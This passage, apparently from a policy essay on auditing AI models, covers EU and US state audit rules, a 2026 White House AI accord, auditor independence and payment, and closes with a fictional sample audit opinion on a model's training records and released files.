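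The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically while they operate. It also requires these systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. Developers of general-purpose models must document where their training data came from. The Act does not prescribe hashes or signatures for any of these records. Providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

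On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls within the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies will meet to set standards themselves, as the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

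The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company designs its own controls and decides what they are intended to do, so a company with no control over changes to its training data could pass the audit.

The accord is voluntary, though its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. A federal law could displace part of the Illinois regime, because the state will accept compliance with federal rules if they require equivalent independent audits, but a voluntary accord would presumably not qualify.

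### Who pays the auditor, and who inspects the work

In Illinois, the developer pays the auditor. The payment must not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. SB 813 similarly allows payment at market rates. These rules prevent the crudest bribes, but an auditor can still fear losing an unhappy client, as Andersen could with Enron.

California deals with one of Andersen's other problems by barring auditors from evaluating systems that they designed or operated. The Legislature weakened a different safeguard while considering AB 1405. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

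Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods and a variety of clients from level 2 upwards, and at level 3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. A state could arrange this by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers, similar to the charge Illinois already imposes on large developers for a share of the cost of administering its act. The developers would still bear the cost, but could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome opinion.

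The auditors need checking too. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body whose standards the government approves and which can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Illinois act does not provide for routine inspection of auditors' work. In California, the agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint and can remove the auditor from the register, while complaints about accountants go to the state's accountancy board. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for at least 10 years, which would give an investigator records to examine.

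Relying on complaints is weak because a developer that has paid for a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders see only the report. A complaint would most likely come from one of the auditor's own employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, choose audit files to inspect without waiting for a complaint.

### A sample opinion

The fictional auditor has strong evidence about the files, a gap in the training record and very little evidence of completeness. When financial auditors disclaim an opinion on accounts as a whole, the standards generally forbid them to add a clean opinion on individual items, because readers might give it too much weight. The claims about a model are easier to separate, and a user who only wants to know whether a download is genuine needs an answer even if the training record is incomplete. But the developer may quote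 only the favourable part in its advertising, so the auditor puts the disclaimer first and forbids the developer to publish extracts.

> To the board of directors and users of the model:
>
> Management is responsible for its five claims about the model released in March and for the records that support them. We tested the claims against the criteria in the appendix.
>
> *Completeness: disclaimer of opinion.* We do not express an opinion on whether other data or models contributed to this model. We found 40,000 unrecorded documents on the training machines, and the logs that might have explained them no longer exist. We could not account for between 4,000 and 16,000 chip-hours. The possible effects could extend to any part of the model.
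>
> *Training: qualified opinion.* In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the gap described here, the recorded training produced the released model in all material respects. Management has no record of the order of the documents in segments 71 to 75, so we could not re-run them. We re-ran 42 of the other 95 segments, chosen at random. This gave us about 95% confidence of finding a false segment if there were five or more among the 95. Our work would probably not detect a small number of added documents.
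>
> *Identity of the files: unqualified opinion.* In our opinion, the released files match the signed manifest, and the training documents match the root registered in January. The machines that answered users in June loaded the released weights and tokenizer. They used the released chat template until June 11 and a revised template, which management has since disclosed, from June 12. Our opinion on the service covers June only.
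>
> We did not examine whether the model is safe, whether the training data is accurate, or whether the developer had the right to use it. The developer paid our fee, which did not depend on our conclusions. The developer may publish this report only in full.
>
> Signed by the lead auditor, July 31
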